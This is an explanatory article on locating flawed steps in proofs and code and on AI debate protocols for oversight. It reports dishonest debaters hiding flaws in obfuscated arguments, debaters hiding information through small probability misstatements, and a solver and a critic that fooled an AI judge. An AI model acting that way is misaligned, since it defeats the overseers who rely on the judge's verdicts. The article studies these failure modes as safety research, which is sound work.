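# How well experts locate the single flawed step in long proofs and codebases

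## What it means to find the flawed step

An AI system might present an argument of several hundred steps, such as a mathematical proof or a program together with the claim that it is safe to run. Exactly one step is wrong, and a person has to decide whether to trust the conclusion. Reading everything is slow, and some arguments are too long for any single reader to finish. Some proposals for supervising AI therefore assume that somebody can send an expert to the one step where the argument fails, and that the expert will judge it correctly. Whether this is realistic depends on people as much as on machines, and the work of mathematicians, journal referees, programmers and security auditors offers a good deal of evidence on it.

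In October 2026, OpenAI released AI-written solutions to 372 open problems in mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that about 42 percent came with a certificate from Lean, a program that checks every inference of a proof written in its own formal language. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen others. *‘Pure insanity’* (Signal Desk, 2026), a digest of reporting by The Verge, attributes the three withdrawals to a sign error, such as a plus where a minus belongs. In a proof without a certificate, catching an error that small depended on a person or another program reading the text.

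### Detection, localisation and adjudication

"Finding the error" can mean three different things. Detection is correctly concluding that something in the text is wrong, without necessarily knowing where. Localisation is identifying the step where it goes wrong. Adjudication is correctly judging whether a step is sound after someone else has pointed to it. An error here means a flaw that makes the argument fail to prove its conclusion or the code fail to do what it should, not a misprint.

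A well-known false proof shows how far apart these tasks can lie. Let a and b be two equal numbers, neither of them zero.

1. a = b
2. a² = ab (multiply both sides by a)
3. a² − b² = ab − b² (subtract b²)
4. (a + b)(a − b) = b(a − b) (factor both sides)
5. a + b = b (divide by a − b)
6. 2b = b (replace a by b)
7. 2 = 1 (divide by b)

Every reader detects that the proof is flawed, because two is not one. Identifying the flawed line is harder. A reader who half remembers that such tricks involve a division might pick line 7, but that line is sound because b is not zero. The flaw is in line 5, which divides by a − b. Since a and b are equal, this is division by zero, which is undefined. Adjudication also takes some care. A reader sent straight to line 5 sees a common factor cancelled from both sides of an equation, which is normally legitimate, and needs line 1 to see why it is invalid here.

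The error in this example is also easier to detect and locate than one in a research proof would be. The conclusion is absurd, so the reader knows at once that some step is wrong. If line 7 had been a plausible answer to an open question, it would not have aroused suspicion. Even a true conclusion can come from a flawed step. For example, a pupil who cancels the sixes in 16/64 gets 1/4, which is correct. The reader of the false proof can also locate the flaw by substituting numbers. With a and b both equal to 1, the first four lines become 1 = 1, 1 = 1, 0 = 0 and 0 = 0, and the fifth becomes 2 = 1, so the flaw is in the step from line 4 to line 5. Few steps in a research paper can be tested so mechanically.

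Professionals can also doubt a paper without being able to find a mistake in it. *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (Greiffenhagen, 2024) draws on 95 interviews, nearly all with editors of mathematics journals. One interviewee had spent several weeks with a colleague on a paper that neither of them believed, and they had not found a mistake. Another editor could get nobody to give an opinion on a paper, and learned at a party that this was because the specialists doubted the result but had not yet found anything wrong with it. These are suspicions rather than detections, because nobody could say whether the papers were in fact wrong. Neither a journal nor the supervisor of an AI system can do much with such a suspicion.

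The reason to treat adjudication as a separate task comes from debate, a supervision method proposed in *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018). Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in short statements, and a human decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Suppose they disagree about the result of a long calculation. One system states the results at the midpoint and the end, its opponent says which half contains the falsehood, and they keep halving until they disagree about a single step. For 300 steps, nine halvings are enough. The systems have then done the localisation, and the human adjudicates by checking one step without reading the other 299. *AI safety via debate* rests the method on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and treats whether this holds in a given setting as an empirical question. That claim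 can fail if the honest system knows the conclusion is false but cannot find the flaw, which is called the obfuscated arguments problem.

### Steps and gaps in a written proof

Pointing to one flawed step assumes that the argument is divided into steps. In a formal proof, each line is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a stated rule, so a computer can check every line. Mathematicians rarely write this way. In *Mathematical Rigor and Proof*, Hamami (2019) describes what he calls the standard view, which is close to an orthodoxy among mathematicians. It holds that a proof is rigorous if and only if one could routinely translate it into a formal proof. On this view, the published text is a sketch. Bourbaki, the collective name of a group of French mathematicians, wrote that an author normally stops where the translation would be "no more than an exercise of patience".

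Whether the translation is routine is disputed. In an earlier paper, *Mathematical Rigor, Proof Gap and the Validity of Mathematical Inference*, Hamami remarks that the people who do such translations almost never find them routine. He treats a step of an ordinary proof as one inference, of the kind an author signals with "hence" or "it follows that". This unit is workable but its size varies, since a single "hence" may cover an argument that another author would spell out over a page.

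Mathematicians deliberately leave routine steps out of proofs. Greiffenhagen explains that a proof with every detail written down would be so long that other mathematicians could hardly take it in, so these omissions are accepted as good writing. Which steps count as routine depends on the reader. Greiffenhagen cites a remark by the mathematician Boas: if Bochner calls something obvious, you can work it out in half an hour, and if von Neumann does, you can prove it in three months, provided you are a genius. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, describe ordinary proofs as full of tacit assumptions and gaps and, fairly often, small mistakes.

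A gap is a step that the text does not justify as written. The philosopher Don Fallis distinguished three kinds, which Hamami's earlier paper sets out. A gap is *inferential* when the sequence of statements the author has in mind is not a proof. It is *enthymematic* when he has a proof in mind but does not write all of it down, and *untraversed* when he never checked directly that each statement follows from the ones before. Because the kinds differ in what the author thought and did, a reader cannot tell them apart from the text alone. An inferential gap is a flaw, an enthymematic gap is harmless to anyone who can fill it in, and an untraversed gap may be either a flaw or harmless.

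Ordinary proofs leave some inferences unwritten, which limits how precisely anyone can locate a flaw. If the faulty inference is one of these, a reader may be able to say only that the error falls between two printed lines. Deciding whether the reader is right then requires reconstructing the missing passage or asking the author for it, because there is no written step to judge. One editor told Greiffenhagen that the natural type of mistake is a gap, where, to the referee, "a miracle happens".

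Formal proofs have no such gaps, but people can seldom read them. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with the company's model Claude. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof consists of millions of lines of Lean. Two organisations that work on Lean and its mathematical library confirmed the result the next day. Although every step is explicit and the proof is correct, a mathematician looking at line 1,400,000 would have little idea what it was for.

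### Steps in a program

In a codebase, the source code for a piece of software, the natural counterpart of a proof step is one line or one change. Every line is written out, so nothing corresponds exactly to an inference that a proof omits. The flawed line is hard to find because whether a line is correct may depend on others far away in the code.

*Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) gives an example that closely resembles line 5 of the false proof. A function in TensorFlow Lite, a library for running machine-learning models on small devices, divides a size by a number called num_splits. If that number is zero, the program crashes. The function alone doesn't show whether the number can be zero, because every part of the program that calls it might check the value first. The division is faulty only if at least one caller lets a zero through.

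Two security researchers manually examined 300 functions that three widely used research collections labelled as vulnerable, meaning that an attacker could exploit them. They judged 151 to be actually vulnerable. In all 151 cases, the function's code alone was not enough to establish the vulnerability. The missing information was most often in another function that the code called, or in the values that callers passed in.

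Flaws in code may still have a location. The sample consists of security flaws from open-source projects, and an ordinary bug such as a wrong formula may well be visible in its own line. The missing context can also be nearby. *Graph Is the Verifier* (2026) describes a case in PJSIP, a library for internet telephony, where a function reads past the end of a block of memory, and the evidence needed to establish this is one type definition and one caller away. A reviewer who reaches the right line can look these up, but has to do so before judging it, so the work of judging a line is mostly reading whatever the line depends on.

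The location of a flaw is sometimes partly a matter of convention. When a check in either the calling function or the called one would have fixed the problem, Risse and his colleagues counted only the called function as vulnerable. They had to choose one, but a reviewer who blamed the caller would have understood the flaw just as well. They also cite earlier work which found that programmers had fixed about a quarter of the vulnerabilities studied in a different function from the one where the failure appeared. Anyone who scores reviewers on naming the right line has to decide beforehand which answers to accept.

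### False alarms

A reader who objects to every step shows no skill, because they catch every flaw only by also raising false alarms, which are reports that a sound step is flawed. A reader who approves every step finds no flaws but can be right more often. If one step in 300 is flawed, that reader is right about 299 of them. Similarly, 95.5 percent of the functions in BigVul, one of the collections that Risse and his colleagues examined, are labeled "secure", so a program that calls every function secure is right 95.5 percent of the time without finding a single vulnerable one.

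The rarer the flaw, the more false alarms matter. A checker who catches the flawed step 90 percent of the time and wrongly objects to 5 percent of sound steps would raise about fifteen false alarms over 300 steps. Only about one objection in eighteen would be real, and someone would have to review them one by one. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) measures this burden as "overhead", the average number of findings a person must examine before confirming one known vulnerability. The hypothetical checker's overhead would be about eighteen, which the 90 percent success rate alone doesn't show.

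Correct reports and false alarms are hard to count because some objections don't claim an error. A referee who writes that he cannot follow a step has reported a gap, not a false step. If the author then supplies the missing lines, the report could be scored as a false alarm or as a fair request for detail. Some reports are easier to score. Greiffenhagen quotes a referee who, in the second round of review, was no longer sure why he had objected to a proof in the first, since the cases now seemed straightforward to verify. False alarms are just as hard to define in code. Many functions that are safe in their own program would be dangerous if another program called them carelessly, so a reviewer who flags every unguarded division can correctly identify a risky line that causes no error in the program under review.

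### What each kind of evidence can measure

In an experiment the investigator knows where the flaw is, at least in principle, and can therefore score detection, localisation and false alarms separately. Few investigators have done so in research on supervising AI. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) observe in *FindTheFlaws* that studies of debate and similar methods have mostly asked whether a judge reached the right verdict on a solution, and far less often whether a judge who rejected it had found the true problem. A reader who rejects the false proof above because of line 7 reaches the right verdict but has missed the flaw and raised a false alarm. *FindTheFlaws* addresses this gap with five collections of long solutions, in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the constructed language Lojban, in which experts had either validated the solution or marked the specific errors.

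An experiment on finding flaws depends on correctly labelled examples. Risse and his colleagues checked 300 functions labelled vulnerable in published collections and found that about half were mislabelled. Two researchers on the team labelled the functions independently and agreed on 82 percent before discussing the rest. The labelling took more than 150 hours. Planting a flaw avoids part of this problem because whoever inserts it knows which line it is on. But the rest of the text may contain other flaws, and a planted flaw may be easier to see than one its author overlooked.

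Case reports concern real proofs and real software, with flaws that nobody planted for a test, and they can record how long a flaw lasted and who found it. But they include only the flaws that came to light. Greiffenhagen mentions a list that Maurice Lecat published in 1935 of some 500 errors by 330 mathematicians. The list shows that published errors were plentiful, but not what share of all errors it contains, because nobody has a list of the ones that readers missed. This survivorship problem does not affect all work equally. Greiffenhagen's editors say that mistakes usually surface when someone tries to use a result, while a mistake in a paper that nobody studies may stay there. Collections of known cases therefore lean towards important work and towards flaws that somebody was able to find, and they can give a lower bound on how much experts miss but not a rate.

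Rewriting a proof so that a computer can check it comes closest to a full count, because the program checks every step. The method covers only the proofs that someone has rewritten, and a person still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original theorem. When Leech and his co-authors wrote about the OpenAI release, four days after it appeared, nobody had yet confirmed this for the certified proofs.

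## Theory: when one step can decide a long argument

Most long arguments are never written in a form that a computer can check, either because nobody has time or because some steps depend on human judgement. Debate is meant for these arguments, and the search by halving is its simplest form. In the general form, one debater supports a claim with several subclaims that together imply it. The opponent picks the subclaim it disputes, the first debater supports that one with further subclaims, and they repeat this until the disputed claim is small enough for a person to judge directly. With ten subclaims at each level, six choices narrow an argument of a million steps to one.

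Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example from software. An AI system proposes a large change to a program, and its opponent objects that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first system traces the function line by line, and the opponent disputes a single line, a call to an outside library. The first system cites the library's documentation, and the opponent replies that the program runs on a different version of the library. The human judge only has to look up a version number and never reads the rest of the change.

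The judge needs to read very little even when the argument is very long. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) studied a version of debate in which one debater writes down the result of every elementary operation in a computation, and the opponent names one result that does not follow from its inputs. For a computation of about a million operations, the judge reads 20 bits to identify the disputed result and three more to check it. Doubling the length of the computation adds one bit.

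These figures hold for debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always find the false subclaim. An opponent that has to guess among ten subclaims at each of six levels reaches the flaw one time in a million. An opponent that chooses correctly nine times out of ten at every level still reaches it only 53 percent of the time. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) makes the general point that a winning strategy may exist without anyone being able to find it. The method also requires the human to judge the last step correctly after seeing almost none of the rest of the argument, and only experiments can show how often people do.

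### Debates between people

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes trials in which people played all the parts. The debaters included several researchers from the project and paid contractors. They argued about physics puzzles that confuse most people but that some experts find easy, such as one about icebergs and one about a ball on a string. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The judges were online workers, and many of the first ones judged badly, apparently because they were inattentive or reasoned poorly, so the team introduced a screening test. To pass, a judge had to get all five critical-reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics problem wrong, which ensured that the debated puzzles were still hard for them.

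At first the dishonest debaters could avoid precise answers, steer the discussion away from their weak points, or use an ambiguous word and decide later what it had meant. To stop this, the team required debaters to state explicit claims and limited each round to a single objection. Debaters could also cross-examine each other about what a statement meant. A teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate answered these questions, so the statement's author could not quietly change its meaning.

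Even under these rules, a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. The debater picks a subclaim that sounds relevant, would probably be true if the wrong answer were right, and is otherwise about as likely to be true as false. The debater then asserts that the subclaim is true and that it implies the wrong answer, and defends these two assertions by repeating the process for each.

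Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with a small example from logic. A debater defending a false claim F picks a statement A that nobody in the debate can confirm or rule out. The debater then asserts that A is true, and that if A is true then F is true. Exactly one of these assertions is false. If A is true, the second is false, because it leads from a truth to a falsehood. If A is false, the first is false. An opponent who doesn't know whether A is true therefore doesn't know which assertion to attack. The debater can split each assertion again with a new uncertain statement, and there will still be exactly one false assertion. After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions, and the opponent can only report that each has about a one in a thousand chance of being the false one.

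As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a debater could construct such an argument for every physics question they had been studying. They saw no easy way to find the flaw without looking at every claim. The honest arguments were also long. One had around 30 claims with less than half of it written out. At the claims where it ended, the two sides' probabilities were no further apart than about 100 percent and 96 percent. A judge often had to be at least 99 percent confident to side with the honest debater there, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

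The trials show that skilled people can do this to each other, but the write-up gives no count of debates won and lost, so it is unclear how often it works. According to a reply beneath the write-up, nobody had systematically shown the arguments to other experts to see whether they could find the flaws. Barnes later suggested, in a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), that the honest debaters may have used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. She also found it plausible that the recipe does not work for every claim.

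### A flaw that both sides know exists

Arguments of this kind are called obfuscated. Someone can be sure that an argument has a flaw without being able to find it, just as one can prove that a number is composite (a product of smaller whole numbers) without finding its factors. If n is an odd prime, dividing 2 to the power n − 1 by n always leaves a remainder of 1. For n = 15, the power is 16,384 and the remainder is 4, which proves that 15 is not prime without using its factors, 3 and 5.

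Barnes and Christiano apply this to RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Faster relatives of the test above quickly establish that it is composite, but no known algorithm can find the two primes efficiently. A dishonest debater can therefore claim that RSA-2048 has no factors and defend this by dividing the candidates into ranges. The ranges only need to cover candidates up to the square root, because a composite number always has a factor there. The debater claims that the lower half of these candidates contains no factor and that the upper half contains none either. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but cannot tell which.

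If the honest debater could always pick the correct half, about a thousand choices would lead to the factor, which is a short debate for a machine. But a debater who could do this could factor the number, and nobody knows how to do that efficiently. The recursion has replaced an easy question, whether the number is composite, with an intractable one.

The dishonest debater can also copy the honest one's complaint. When the honest side offers a proof that the test for composite numbers is reliable, the dishonest side replies that some step must be wrong, though it cannot say which. A judge who checks a few steps finds nothing wrong in either argument. Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would defeat debate, because a judge could learn that checking the proof is much easier than factoring. Failure to find an error in the proof is then good evidence that it has none, while failure to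 find a factor is only weak evidence that none exists. They are concerned about arguments like those about physics, where the honest debater may be unable to convince a judge that the opponent would have found a flaw if there were one.

### Checking steps at random

When neither debater can point to the flaw, the judge can still check some steps at random. Suppose that k of an argument's N steps are flawed. A single random check misses all of the flaws with probability 1 − k/N. If the judge makes m independent checks, the chance of hitting at least one flaw is

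1 − (1 − k/N)^m

If one step in a 1,000-step argument is flawed, a judge who checks twenty steps at random has a chance of 1 − 0.999^20, or about 2 percent, of finding it. This formula allows the judge to draw the same step twice, but the chance is still exactly 2 percent if all twenty steps are different. The judge would have to check 500 different steps to have an even chance. Finding no flaw in twenty checks is also very weak evidence that the argument is sound. A judge who initially put the chance of a flaw at 50 percent should now put it at 49.5 percent.

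Checks are much more likely to succeed if a false conclusion requires many flaws. With 10 flawed steps in 1,000, twenty checks succeed 18 percent of the time, and with 100 flawed steps they succeed 88 percent. These figures apply only if the judge recognises a flaw on seeing it. If the judge does so only half the time, the 2 percent becomes 1 percent.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that people may be able to trust an argument only when random search would find its flaws. The argument must be either short enough to search or robust enough that its conclusion could be false only if it had many flaws. They believed that many important decisions cannot be justified by either kind of argument.

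### Writing out the whole argument

One response is to give up the recursion. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) presents protocols in which the honest debater can always succeed with a manageable amount of computation, even against an opponent with vastly more. One debater writes out the full argument step by step. The opponent can dispute any step, and the judge examines only that step.

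*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes the version for human judgements that vary from one occasion to the next. At each step, the first debater states the probability of a yes. If the opponent disputes it, the judge collects many answers to that question and compares their average with the stated probability. Holland and colleagues also found a weakness unrelated to hidden flaws. A debater can misstate these probabilities slightly without losing, and over many rounds can use these small misstatements to convey information irrelevant to the question.

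Doubly-efficient debate requires someone to write out the whole argument. In the software example, the first system would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. For a mathematical proof of a thousand steps, this is not much work for an AI system. Its opponent can read every step and only needs to recognise a bad one when it sees it. The obfuscated arguments problem is most serious when the full argument would be too long even for the debaters, so that they have to choose which parts to expand. The problem also remains if the opponent cannot judge individual steps better than chance.

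### Estimating probabilities in place of naming the flaw

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2025 prover-estimator protocol keeps the recursion but no longer requires anyone to find the flaw in a dishonest argument. One debater, the prover, defends an answer, and the other, the estimator, says how likely each part of the defence is to be true.

1. The prover gives its answer, and the estimator states how likely the claim is to be true.
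2. The prover says whether this probability is too high, too low or about right.
3. The prover splits the claim into subclaims.
4. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims. It can also state how they depend on each other, for instance that exactly one of them is false.
5. The rules compare the estimator's first figure with the probability that its new figures imply for the same claim. If the two differ in the direction the prover named, the prover gains points and the estimator loses them. If they differ in the other direction, the prover loses points.
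6. The prover chooses one subclaim, and the debate repeats from step 2 with that subclaim as the new claim.
7. At the last level, a human judges the remaining claim, and the estimator's figure is compared with the human's answer.

The important change from ordinary debate is in step 6, where the prover has to find a mistake in the estimator's probabilities. In ordinary debate the critic has to choose where to look, so it loses if it cannot find the flaw.

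Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator can defend itself by reporting this uncertainty accurately. It gives each subclaim a 90 percent chance of being true and the main claim, which needs all ten, no chance. These probabilities are consistent, so the prover gains nothing by comparing them. If the prover instead picks a subclaim and says 90 percent is too low, and a human judges it immediately, the prover gains 0.1 points nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 points the tenth time, for an average gain of zero.

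An honest prover wins instead by following the estimator's worst estimate down the tree. If the estimator gives a true claim a low probability, it must either keep giving wrong estimates until a human contradicts it or switch to accurate ones along the way, which makes its estimates inconsistent. The prover collects points when either happens. The rewards grow each round, so a late gain outweighs any earlier losses.

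Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that a suitable estimator exists and needs computing effort comparable to the prover's. How comparable depends heavily on the number of subclaims at each level, because the bound on the estimator's size contains the factor 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is 64 for two and about a billion for ten. The proof also constructs the estimator using the true answers, which nobody has in practice. It therefore shows that good estimates are possible, but training would have to produce them.

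### Why a proof fails the stability condition

The guarantee for honest provers depends on stability, which roughly means that small errors about the subclaims don't cause a large error about the claim they support. An argument is ρ-stable at a given split if, for every ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε. A small ρ means the argument is robust.

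Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies of a drug find it effective. Suppose two thirds of the studies do. To overturn the majority, one sixth of all the studies would have to be wrong, which is a quarter of the favourable ones. Even if the errors are spread as evenly as possible, each favourable study has to be doubted with probability one quarter, so ρ is 4, almost regardless of the number of studies.

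A mathematical proof is at the other extreme. Suppose its conclusion depends on all 1,000 steps, and someone puts an error in one step chosen at random. Each step has a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, but the conclusion is wrong every time, so ρ is 1,000. The consistency check fails here because an estimator could reject a sound proof by lowering its confidence in each step by a tenth of a percentage point, and no individual figure would look unreasonable.

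Barnes commented on Brown-Cohen and Irving that any argument in which errors can accumulate is "out", including a proof that requires every step to be correct. She was responding to an earlier definition of stability, but long chains of necessary steps fail the current one too. Brown-Cohen and Irving largely agree. They say mathematical proofs are a likely example of arguments that depend too precisely on individual subclaims, and suggest that debaters could supply machine-checkable Lean proofs for the mathematical parts and use prover-estimator debate for the rest.

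The case that a program works may or may not depend on a single step. A program that fails if any of its lines is wrong resembles a proof. But the authors point out that a reviewer can often estimate where bugs are likely without finding one, and can then ask for tests. If many independent tests support the claim that the program works, no single test is decisive. Brown-Cohen and Irving proved that stable arguments exist whenever there is enough independent evidence for the basic claims. It is still not known whether such evidence can usually be found, or whether a human judge could tell that three pieces of evidence are independent.

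When an argument is unstable, the protocol errs towards rejecting it. A dishonest prover still does badly, but an honest one may also lose while defending a correct proof. A supervisor would be protected from false proofs but might not learn that a correct one was sound.

The paper lists other limits. Its result concerns averages over many questions, so the judge may be wrong about any particular one. It suggests future work on protocols that cope with systematic errors in human judgement and prevent debaters from hiding information in the subclaims. Irving added, in reply to a comment, that the two debaters must be similar, because a much stronger prover could make arguments that the estimator had no defence against. The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper also contained an error, which came from defining stability with the wrong kind of probability. Three researchers, now co-authors,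 found and fixed it.

### Tests and a successor in 2026

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train language models with the prover-estimator protocol on multiple-choice questions about long passages of text. Most of the models had one billion parameters, and none had more than eight billion. Larger models stood in for the human judge. Training did not work. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 percent, and the prover's rewards remained mostly negative. In a sample debate from a three-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator kept giving probabilities close to 50 percent.

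Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what training can teach a model. The experiment can't separate that explanation from the weakness of the models, which had trouble producing even coherent subclaims. It also included no arguments with deliberately hidden flaws, so it did not test the protocol on the problem it was meant to solve.

A simpler kind of debate has done better. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe training in which one model solves a competition mathematics problem, a second criticises the solution, and an AI judge decides whether it is correct. Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge. Adding a critic closed about 45 percent of the gap in peak accuracy between training with the judge alone and training with the true answers. But a critic rewarded for winning has a reason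 to report a flaw whether or not it has found one. The critics did try to point to specific mistakes, but they also used bold type and capital letters and insisted that the solution contained a catastrophic flaw. The researchers had to limit the length of the criticism, because in preliminary runs without a limit the critic fooled the judge and accuracy collapsed.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces the estimator with a critic that picks subclaims at random. The critic first checks how sensitive the argument is to errors in its subclaims, using a measure equivalent to ρ. If the argument is too sensitive, the prover loses at once. Otherwise the critic draws a subclaim, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues there. In the example of the studies, each draw catches a lying prover at least a quarter of the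 time, so ten independent draws would do so at least 94 percent of the time. The critic doesn't need to know which study is bad. The protocol's guarantee holds for each individual question, unlike the guarantee for prover-estimator debate.

This does not help with long proofs. The number of debates needed grows as ρ^d, where d is the number of levels and ρ is the sensitivity at each level. An argument with six levels and a sensitivity of 4 requires a few thousand debates. If each claim depends on ten subclaims, all of them necessary, six levels require about a million debates, which is as many as there are steps.

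Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if the only way to learn whether a step is sound is to ask the human. This holds even for a checker that sees the whole argument and chooses each question based on earlier answers. If a proof needs all of its 1,000 steps and the checker can ask twenty questions, there is always some flawed version that the checker is at most 2 percentage points more likely to reject than the sound one, which matches the 2 percent for random checking.

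The model assumes that every step looks alike until a human judges it. This matters because a mathematician reading a proof, or a programmer reading code, may notice that one passage is suspiciously brief or that a familiar method rarely works in such a case. Barnes sees a similar solution for debate when the debaters understand an argument well enough to tell quickly which branch would contain a flaw. How much better an expert can do than random checking therefore depends on how well experience directs their attention to the right step.

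## Experiments on mathematicians and reviewers reading for errors

Researchers in mathematics education have run several experiments with proofs of five to twenty lines, short enough that a reader has time to check every step. They usually did so to compare mathematicians with their students. They mostly asked whether the whole proof was valid and did not score whether the reader could identify the flawed line, so their results concern detecting errors more than locating them.

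### Verdicts on short proofs

Weber (2008), in *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, asked eight mathematicians to think aloud while judging arguments in number theory. All eight did research and had refereed papers, but none specialised in number theory. Weber presented four of the arguments as students' attempts to prove that if n² is divisible by 3, then n is too. He presented four harder ones as submissions to an expository journal, and most participants ran out of time before reaching the last two. All eight agreed on only two of the four student arguments, and rejected both.

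In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (2012), Inglis and Alcock reused the four student arguments and one of the harder ones, and added a new argument from calculus. Their readers were 12 research mathematicians and 18 first-year students at Loughborough University. Each read the arguments alone, without a time limit, on a screen with hidden cameras that recorded eye movements. The table shows how many readers in each group accepted each argument.

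| Argument | Mathematicians, Weber | Mathematicians, Inglis and Alcock | Students, Inglis and Alcock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divisibility by 3, confused cases (clear mistake) | 0 of 8 | 0 of 12 | 9 of 18 |
| Divisibility by 3, assumes the conclusion (clear mistake) | 0 of 8 | 0 of 12 | 11 of 18 |
| Infinitely many primes of the form 4k + 1 (clear mistake) | 0 of 8 | 0 of 12 | 8 of 18 |
| Divisibility by 3, "the real thing" | 7 of 8 | 7 of 12 | 11 of 18 |
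| Divisibility by 3, "the gap" | 2 of 8 | 5 of 12 | 4 of 18 |
| Integral of 1/x | not used | 6 of 12 | 11 of 18 |

Over the two studies, 20 mathematicians gave 60 verdicts on the three arguments with clear mistakes, all of them rejections. The students accepted the same arguments 28 times out of 54, about the rate expected from random guessing.

In the argument about primes, the mathematicians had to notice a false claim about prime factors. The argument starts from the assumption that only finitely many primes leave remainder 1 when divided by 4. Multiplying them all together and adding 4 gives a number that also leaves remainder 1 and that none of them divides. The contradiction depends on the claim that every number with this remainder has a prime factor with the same remainder. This is false, because 9 leaves remainder 1 but its only prime factor, 3, leaves remainder 3. A reader who tested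 the claim only on 5, 13 and 17 would have found nothing wrong.

All the theorems in these experiments are true, so an absurd conclusion could not have alerted anyone, as it does in the proof that two equals one. The mathematicians must have objected to something in the reasoning or the writing. But 20 people is a small sample. If 14 percent of mathematicians overlooked a particular flaw, everyone in a group of 20 would still catch it about one time in twenty. The mistakes were also of a kind that teachers see often, in texts that took a few minutes to read.

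The mathematicians were much less consistent on the other arguments. Annie and John Selden, the research mathematicians who first used the student arguments in an experiment, considered one of them plainly valid and called it "the real thing". It shows that if n is not a multiple of 3, then n² leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3. Weber, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos point out in *How mathematicians obtain conviction* that only 14 of the 20 mathematicians in the two studies accepted it. If the Seldens were right, the other six rejected a valid eight-line proof.

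### Missed errors or different standards

A split vote can mean that some readers missed a flaw that others saw, or that they all saw the same thing and disagreed about whether it was acceptable. The vote alone therefore doesn't show that any reader failed to find a flaw.

Weber gave eight mathematicians an argument called "the gap," which sets n² equal to 3x, rewrites this as n · n = 3x, and concludes immediately that 3 divides n. This step works because 3 is prime, and a prime that divides a product must divide one of the factors, but the argument never mentions primes. The step would fail with 4 in place of 3, since 4 divides 2² but does not divide 2. All eight mathematicians noticed the omission and knew which theorem would repair it, yet five called the argument invalid, two called it valid, and one said it depended on what the student had already learned.

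In this case, all eight experts located the gap, but they disagreed about what a student on that course could assume, and their verdicts differed. One mathematician rejected the argument, although he thought it could be salvaged. He reasoned that a teacher would hardly set this exercise for a class that already knew the theorem about primes, so the student could not have been using it.

Some objections to "the real thing" concerned the writing. Weber's one dissenter disliked the awkward presentation of its first three lines, and one Loughborough mathematician said the author had most of the ingredients but had not put them in the right order. An editor might fairly ask for a rewrite on these grounds, but neither objection was about a false inference.

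The calculus argument is harder to classify. The usual rule for integrating x^k gives x^(k+1)/(k+1) plus a constant, which fails at k = −1 because it divides by zero. The argument chooses the constant so that the formula becomes (x^(k+1) − 1)/(k+1), which approaches the correct answer, the natural logarithm of x, as k approaches −1. But it relies on unspecified "properties of e" and assumes without proof that the integral of x^k approaches the integral of 1/x. One mathematician objected that it was unclear how the author had defined the exponential and the logarithm. Another thought the argument was probably valid but saw "a lot of assumptions sort of hidden under the hood". Some of the six who accepted it may have weighed these assumptions, and others may not have noticed them.

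Inglis and Alcock suggested that if some readers had simply missed a problem, talking with a colleague who had seen it should quickly produce agreement. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, tried something similar with 109 research mathematicians and an argument for the same integral. The mathematicians again disagreed substantially, and applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the argument. The researchers then showed those who had accepted it a reason other mathematicians had given for rejecting it, and most did not change their verdict.

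This suggests that mathematicians apply different standards, although people may also defend a verdict they have just given. The difference between pure and applied mathematicians also suggests different standards. Those who rejected the argument were more confident than those who accepted it, but this fits either explanation, because someone who rejects a proof has found a specific problem, while someone who accepts it has only failed to find one.

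A better test would ask readers to name the weakest step before giving a verdict, and to say separately whether that step is true and whether the text justifies it. Readers who name the disputed step but still accept it have a different standard from those who reject it, while readers who never mention it, and change their minds when they see the objection, have missed it. The test would also show some readers a bad objection, to measure how many change their verdict after any criticism. Weber's think-aloud method is similar to the first part of this test, and it suggests that readers disagreed about "the gap" because their standards differed.

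Mathematicians agree much more about ordinary proofs than about unusual ones. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians whether each of five arguments was a proof. They disagreed about an argument that relied on a computer and one that relied on a picture, but regarded both as atypical and knew that many colleagues might judge them differently. There was a strong consensus that the typical proofs, which used standard methods of inference, were valid.

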